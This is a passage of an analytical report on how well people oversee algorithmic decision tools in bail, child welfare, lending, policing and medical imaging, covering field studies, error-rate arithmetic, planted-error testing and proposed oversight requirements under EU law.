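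At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had about the same experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker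 judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after another defendant from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest was almost no evidence of the risk posed by the next defendant.

Few of these judges gave defendants a real hearing. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked no questions. A defendant who had just found a job might never have had the chance to mention it. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting people override a score based on a file, but much weaker evidence against letting them override it after a real hearing.

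In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's work and family. This may be one reason judges there did better than the tool. The two studies also measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness and tested only whether the judges or the tool ranked defendants better. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them if somebody sets its cut-off too low.

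Both studies count an arrest as proof that releasing someone was a mistake. If the police patrol one district more heavily, defendants who live there will be rearrested more often for the same behaviour. A judge who releases a man from that district, having correctly judged him no more dangerous than anyone else, may then look less accurate than an algorithm that learned from the same lopsided arrests. Randomly assigning judges cannot correct this, because the fault is in how the studies measure success.

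*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. This fits Albright's account of judges using advice as cover, and it suggests that accountability to voters lacks the benefits that accountability for accuracy had in the flight simulator.

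### Whether overrides differ by race

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 study by Albright, which found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants in Kentucky widened after a pretrial reform for two reasons. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the lenient recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black, apparently because they interpreted the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

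A court that audits its judges one at a time would miss the first of these causes. Every judge in the state could treat Black and white defendants identically, and the reform would still help white defendants more if the judges who ignored it worked mainly where Black defendants lived.

Other results are more reassuring. Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for differing trends across Kentucky. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little effect on racial differences, but they found signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. In the mid-Atlantic city, low-risk defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were more likely to be non-white, homeless or without a telephone than those they released. The detained defendants also had more previous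 arrests, so these differences alone do not prove that the judges discriminated.

### Child welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors on the job comes from a telephone hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records, among others. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the authorities will later take the child into care, the case is marked for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

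A software fault then made some of the scores wrong. Certain database queries returned zero when they should have found a record, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real reports of child abuse. The county could later calculate the scores the tool should have displayed, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare them with the scores screeners saw in 11,802 cases.

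Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were apparently right to investigate more of the first group, because after an investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, but to only 15% of the others in that range.

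Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to this. Social workers therefore often visited families that should have had an ordinary score, although what the caller had said may have justified some of these visits.

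Screeners could correct the scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the tool had failed to count. Participants in most of the laboratory experiments could only look again at the facts behind the score. The screeners had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would correct scores as well, since they would never have learned to work without it. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI raises the same worry.

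The study was retrospective, so it cannot prove which of these conditions mattered most. It also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although that score was only a prediction. The screeners fixed individual cases without discovering the fault, because the tool showed them a number but none of the facts behind it. A screener who disagreed with a score could not tell that the software had counted a family's history as zero. Displaying those facts might have exposed the fault much sooner, but it might also have persuaded busy screeners that they did not need to open the records.

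### Who reviews a loan in a German bank

Banks publish far less than American courts about what their staff do with scores. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, is based on interviews with people in the industry. It describes a common arrangement in which the bank combines scores from outside agencies with its own data to rate each application green, yellow or red. Green applications are approved and red ones are refused. Yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and decides.

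The most expert person sees the doubtful cases, much as the Swedish trial sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists. Front-desk staff deal with the customer and can see the scores, but have no authority to change a clear result. If the woman with the hospital stay gets a yellow light, an analyst may hear about her illness, but if she gets a red one, she depends on a front-desk employee who thinks her case is worth pursuing and knows whom to ask.

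One adviser had assumed that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until he spoke to a colleague who found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand. Someone with the same income who applied online, or whose adviser did not consult a colleague, would probably have been refused. Binns warned about this uneven use of discretion.

HIIG also found that nobody involved had a full view of the process. Some employees did not know whether their bank's system used AI or fixed if-then rules, which most German banks still rely on. Employees who do not know how a result came about may accept it too readily or doubt it too much. HIIG concludes that human judgment is indispensable in lending, but interviews with people who exercise that judgment cannot establish this. The study does not record how often analysts reversed a result or whether the borrowers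 they approved repaid.

Costello, Down and Mehta tested the value of discretion more directly in *Machine + Man* (2020), a field experiment with companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. They let some of these lenders, chosen at random, adjust a machine-generated credit assessment. The adjustments improved the assessments, which suggests that the lenders had useful information about their customers that the model lacked. A supplier who has traded with a shop for years is more likely to have such information than an underwriter with two minutes to review an unfamiliar file. The experiment is also weak evidence about discrimination against consumers, because it covered credit between businesses.

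Lenders also lack outcomes for the people they refuse. Suppose the underwriter with 240 refusals a day reverses 20 of them, and 18 of those borrowers repay. The bank can see that most of the reversals were sound, but it learns nothing about the 220 refusals she confirmed, even if 100 of those applicants would have repaid. A credit bureau can sometimes see how a rejected applicant handled a loan if another lender approved one, but a higher interest rate may have made that loan harder to repay. If the bank retrains a model on its own borrowers, the data will also not show which of the people it turned away would have repaid.

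### What enforcement cases reveal

Regulators can demand files that researchers never see. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused cards to several customers with good credit and did not properly explain why.

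Both cases came to light because the customers had good reason to think the refusal was a mistake. Someone with four missed payments on her record is more likely to assume the software was right and less likely to complain, so complaints are a poor guide to how many refusals are wrong. They do show what happens when a customer asks for help. In these cases, the companies did not even give customers the reasons they needed to contest the decision.

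In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, and no court ruled on them. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups, and that one model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. She also alleged that the company had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its own staff.

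If that was so, the software had learned to imitate the underwriters. A model trained to predict an underwriter's decisions counts as accurate whenever it repeats them, including prejudiced ones, whereas a model trained to predict repayment can at least be checked against whether borrowers repay. Asking the same underwriters to review the software's refusals would then be of little use, because they would mostly agree with it.

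## How to test human oversight, and what it would need in each field

A bank has to test its underwriters to find out whether they improve on the software's decisions, and it must first decide what makes a good reviewer.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An organisation can check all four, though some much more easily than others.

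*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In Poland, according to the EDPS, advisers at public job centres had the authority to change the category an algorithm had assigned to an unemployed person, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes. An auditor who read only the official rules would have missed this. At a bank, a better check is to have an underwriter reverse the refusals of some fictitious applicants and see whether the system then issues loan offers.

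*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. An examiner could give the underwriter ten files and ask her what relevant information the model lacks in each, and what she would do next. For the woman who was in hospital, a good answer is to ask the woman why she missed the four payments.

*Self-control* means that she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom can take this away, so the bank should compare how many errors she catches in the first and last hours of a shift. Some reviewing jobs make concentration very hard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer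 and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses.

*Fitting intentions* means that the underwriter wants to reduce risks, with due regard for everyone's interests. Nobody can observe this directly, but the bank can examine her incentives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments. The EDPS reports that staff could in theory have stopped wrong demands, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. An underwriter whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a similar incentive. Sterz and colleagues add that people may let an error stand if overriding it means filing a report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface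 one".

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility, too, requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An underwriter with two minutes per file may not know enough to be morally responsible for the mistakes she misses, even if her contract makes her answerable for them. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash, than participants with one.

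### How many reversals have to be right

An underwriter can meet all four conditions reasonably well and still make the bank's decisions worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is simple to calculate for yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The overseer corrects a share *h* of these errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is:

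*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Oversight reduces errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, an overseer who corrects half of the 50 errors leaves 25. If she also reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 new errors, and the final error rate is 4.4%. If she reverses 3% of them, the final rate is 5.35%, which is higher than it would be without an overseer.

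*h* has to be more than four times *f* at an error rate of 20%, more than 19 times at 5%, and more than 99 times at 1%. The more accurate the software is, the more selective the overseer has to be. When the software is wrong once in 100 decisions, an overseer who catches every error still does harm if she reverses more than about 1% of the sound decisions.

Put another way, more than half of her reversals must be right. The underwriter who corrected three of 24 mistaken refusals but lent to five people who could not afford it fails this test. The threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a hospital considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a needless recall, a radiologist who recalls women the software has cleared does more good than harm as long as more than one in 11 of those recalls finds a tumour.

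An overseer who reduces errors overall can also widen the gap between groups. In this example, she helps everyone, but she is better at spotting mistakes about majority applicants:

| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors by the system | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 600 (6%) |
| Errors she corrects | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Errors she adds | 76 | 36 | 112 |
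| Final errors | 236 (2.95%) | 176 (8.8%) | 412 (4.12%) |

The system was wrong twice as often about minority applicants as about others, and the final decisions after human review were wrong three times as often. A bank that measured only total errors would miss this and conclude that the review had worked.

### Planting errors

The bank can't put numbers into the formula if it doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong. One solution is to plant some errors and see whether the underwriter finds them.

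Suppose she catches all of 59 planted errors. If her true catch rate were only 95%, she would have a 4.8% chance of doing this (0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times). The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that her rate is above 95%. If she misses one, the bank needs a total of 93 planted errors to support the same claim. A weaker claim needs far fewer, and catching five out of five is enough to show with the same confidence that she catches more than half.

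The bank must also mix in decisions it knows are correct, because an underwriter who reversed everything would catch all 59 errors. It needs enough planted files from each group to compare the groups. If one file in every 50 contained a planted error, an underwriter who reads 240 files a day would take about 12 working days to see 59 errors, and several times as long if the bank wanted 59 for each group.

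Airport security already tests screeners during live work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether she spotted them. AESIA would keep its forced errors out of live use because they could cause real errors. Both positions make sense, since a fictitious bag or loan applicant harms nobody, while a false insulin dose entered for a real patient might be given to her.

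Planted errors cover only mistakes that someone thought of planting, and these may be more obvious than real ones. They are also better at testing how reviewers read files than how they listen to people. If a bank plants the file of an invented applicant who missed payments through illness, the underwriter can learn the reason only by telephoning the applicant, so the bank would have to hire an actor to take the call.

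### Logs, time and outcomes

Logs are cheaper, and they cover every decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, checks logs for the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator, any risk flags and a link to the software version. AESIA says the log should also contain what the system proposed and what the person finally did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, suggests also recording the reviewer's judgment before she sees the system's. A bank that did this could count how often its underwriters changed their minds to match the score.

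Even with good logs, override rates alone are weak evidence of whether oversight works. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Suppose a yes-or-no system is wrong 5% of the time and officers override it 5% of the time. The overrides would remove every error if officers changed only wrong ratings, but would double the error rate to 10% if they changed only correct ones. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that people also review individual cases.

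Time per case can reveal impossible workloads. The bank could measure how long competent underwriters need to reach a good decision on a sample of files, then compare this with the time it allows them. But a file can stay open while the underwriter is away, and an expert may need only 30 seconds for an easy case. Logs also won't show a manager's unwritten rule against overrides. Wilson and colleagues plan to observe people at work as well as survey them, which might reveal such a rule.

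Outcome audits compare decisions with what happened later. They can't easily show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but a bank could lend to a random few of those just below its cut-off and see whether they repay, where the law on affordable lending allows this. The EDPS points out that errors found by auditing past decisions may already have done harm, and that these audits don't help people outside the sample. A random sample can also include too few people from a small group to show how that group is treated. If 2% of refused applicants belong to a minority, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, so the bank should sample that group more heavily.

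### Checklists and experiments

A regulator has to decide how much of this to demand. In their 2025 paper on testing compliance with oversight rules, Langer and colleagues compare two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor with a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, but oversight could pass every check and still fail. Longer lists only partly solve the problem. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) of the AI Act into questions such as how a company logs overrides and whether more than one person oversees each case. These are good questions, but a company can answer them without knowing whether its recruiters correct any of the system's mistakes.

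At the other extreme, researchers would watch real overseers at work and measure which errors they catch. Langer and colleagues note that this takes money and expertise that small firms lack, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against when the question is fairness. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where its result is unclear.

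That is a reasonable compromise for low-volume systems. A bank that refuses thousands of people a month could plant a few dozen files at little cost compared with its underwriters' salaries, and regulators could fairly expect it to. Whoever runs the test should set the pass mark beforehand, because Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

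### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, others require human discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

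He argues that such rules are worse than useless, because they make bad systems look acceptable. If an agency can answer every complaint about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, the agency has less reason to fix or drop the algorithm. He finds the same evasion in the *Loomis* judgment on risk scores in sentencing. If the score changes no sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it changes some, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about the score's quality.

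The rules also shift blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigation was poor, but as Green points out, the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green would put the burden on the institution, in two stages. A public agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits, and he mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

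- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the algorithm can mostly decide.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If people and software will work together, the agency would have to test how they do so before launch, normally with members of the public first and then with the officials who will do the job. After launch, it would monitor their work, for instance by checking officials' overrides of the software for racial disparities. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments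 to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

The AI Act will require some deployers to describe their human oversight before they start using a system, but it won't require them to show that the oversight works or to get anyone's approval.

### The case for keeping individual review

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, lists Green among researchers who would abandon human oversight altogether. This is unfair, since Green says that simply removing oversight is not the answer. Both want oversight tested before anyone relies on it. If it fails, Walter would limit or prohibit the human oversight, while Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision.

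Neither banning the algorithm nor removing the people is right in every case, so an agency has to compare three arrangements: the software alone, the person alone, and the two together. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) made this comparison for decisions about which families to investigate. People who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities than people without it. Their disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social class were also smaller than those estimated for the algorithm alone. This result and the Allegheny County screeners' correction of faulty scores are good evidence that individual review does not always fail.

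Oversight may also improve with practice. Walter describes an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped people recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions helped with both. In Green and Chen's tests, feedback didn't reliably help, so an organisation should test it before relying on it.

Defenders of individual review also argue that if its purpose is to give someone a hearing, it can be worthwhile even when it corrects few mistakes. Error rates can't settle that argument, so this kind of review needs a different test. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that the number of complaints is a poor measure, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. It suggests looking at whether people can actually use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it changes the result and whether someone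 new re-examines the case. An auditor could also check whether the reply deals with what the applicant said.

Green is right that an institution should have to defend its system before it hires people to check it. A good system can still need those people, and what they need to do the job differs between policing, lending and medicine. The tables below separate existing law from proposals. The AI Act dates are for new systems.

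### Policing

An analyst overseeing crime maps needs resident surveys and random patrols to find unrecorded offences, and the power to withdraw a misleading map. This is a proposal, since the AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover most crime maps.

Officers who check face matches can catch some of the software's false matches, but a police force has to test them with the software and settings it will use. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people significantly reduced the false matches of commercial software. At stricter settings the software made fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot. Reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between four products, even when the products performed comparably on their own. Suppose a loose setting produces 100 false matches, of which officers catch 80, and a strict one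 produces 40, of which they catch 20. Twenty innocent people get stopped in both cases. The strict setting would still save officers' time, but it might miss more wanted people.

| | What oversight needs | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two trained people check each face match separately | AI Act, Article 14(5) | EU law from December 2027, but other laws can waive the second check for police |
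| When | Facts link a suspect to a crime before software profiles them | AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | EU law now |
| | The officer records her own view before seeing a risk score | Green and Chen's experiments | Proposal |
| Information | The force investigates possible bias in its software | Equality duty, as applied in *Bridges* | British law now |
| | The officer sees the error rates for each group and the facts behind a score | The faulty scores in Allegheny County | Proposal |
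| Time | Enough for trained officers to pass a planted-error test | Sterz and colleagues on time pressure | Proposal |
| Power | The officer has the authority to depart from the output | AI Act, Article 26 | EU law from December 2027 |
| | She needs no more approval to reject an alert than to act on it | The supervisor's approval that screeners needed to close a case | Proposal |
| Record | The force keeps automatic logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | EU law from December 2027 |
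| | It also keeps the officer's first view, final action and reasons until the case and any appeal end | AESIA on recording both actions | Proposal |

Stopping someone in the street leaves no time for a real hearing, so the check before the stop matters most. Before a decision to prosecute or detain, the suspect should be able to see and correct the record behind a risk score. EU law doesn't ensure this, because its right to human intervention in police decisions covers only decisions that software makes alone.

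### Credit

A lender needs two overseers: an underwriter to reconsider individual refusals, and a statistician to look for patterns across thousands of refusals and in the underwriter's reversals.

The underwriter can't give 240 people a day a proper hearing, so the bank has to choose which cases she hears. It should send her every refusal that an applicant contests, some cases that fall just below the cut-off and a few chosen at random. Without the random cases, nobody would learn about mistakes that affect people who never complain. If applicants contest more refusals than she can handle, the bank has to hire another underwriter rather than shorten the hearings.

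| | What oversight needs | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A person reconsiders a refusal on request | Consumer Credit Directive | EU law since November 2026 for most unsecured consumer loans |
| | That person did not make the original decision | *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* | Proposal |
| When | The review happens before the refusal takes effect, if the applicant may lose a home by waiting | The limits of review after the event | Proposal |
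| Information | The applicant gets an intelligible explanation and can give her side | Consumer Credit Directive; GDPR, for solely automated decisions | EU law now |
| | The underwriter sees facts that the model did not use | The better bail judges' use of such information | Proposal |
| Time | The bank sets it by measuring how long good decisions take | Sterz's conditions | Proposal |
| Power | The reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result | European regulators' guidelines on the GDPR | How regulators read existing law |
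| | She loses no pay or standing for a well-reasoned reversal | Robodebt's targets | Proposal |
| Record | The bank keeps the system's automatic logs with its other financial records | AI Act, Article 26 | EU law from December 2027 |
| | It also records reasons for reversals and for a sample of agreements, with results for each group | The Commission's lending experiment | Proposal |

Outside the EU, British applicants can obtain human intervention after a significant refusal that was solely automated, but borrowers in the United States and India have no general right to it.

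The statistician may struggle to find disparities if the bank doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity. She could ask volunteers to state theirs, or submit pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in details such as a name or postcode. These pairs would test the underwriter as well as the model.

### Diagnosis

Gaube and colleagues show how a hospital could divide up oversight of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects errors in individual reports. A senior radiologist audits decisions, while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the software's performance. A committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. This handles unequal error rates better than asking each radiologist to be extra careful with some patients, because the committee can see figures that an individual radiologist can't.

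When Gaube and colleagues applied the same template to hiring, they found that dividing responsibility between two overseers might lead each to leave a problem to the other. The hospital should therefore name one person to make each decision about the software, including where to set the threshold for flagging a scan.

| | What oversight needs | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The hospital assigns competent, trained overseers | AI Act, Article 26 | EU law from August 2028 |
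| | A doctor reads uncertain scans and those of patients who ask for one | The chest X-ray experiment | Proposal |
| When | For uncertain scans, the doctor gives her own reading before she sees the software's | The skin disease experiment | Proposal |
| Information | The supplier states the software's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups | AI Act, Article 13 | EU law from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it for medical software |
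| | The doctor has the patient's clinical history | The chest X-ray experiment | Proposal |
| Time | Some of the time that software saves goes to difficult scans | The Swedish screening trial | Proposal |
| Power | The doctor can depart from the output | AI Act, Article 14 | EU law from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it for medical software |
| Record | An independent inquiry can establish why a patient died | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 2 | Existing law in Europe |
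| | The hospital keeps the software version, threshold, output and both readings | What such an inquiry would need to know | Proposal |

Hospitals can easily plant errors because they have old scans with known outcomes. They could add scans of cancers that the software missed to a radiologist's usual workload, and tell her as soon as she has read each one that the patient has already been treated. They should include patients of different ages and breast densities, since a radiologist who catches every planted tumour in easy images may still miss those in difficult ones.

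The reviewer also needs practice without the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling unaided work and regularly measuring how many planted faults the reviewer still catches. A radiology department could use old scans for this practice too, so that no current patient loses the software's help.
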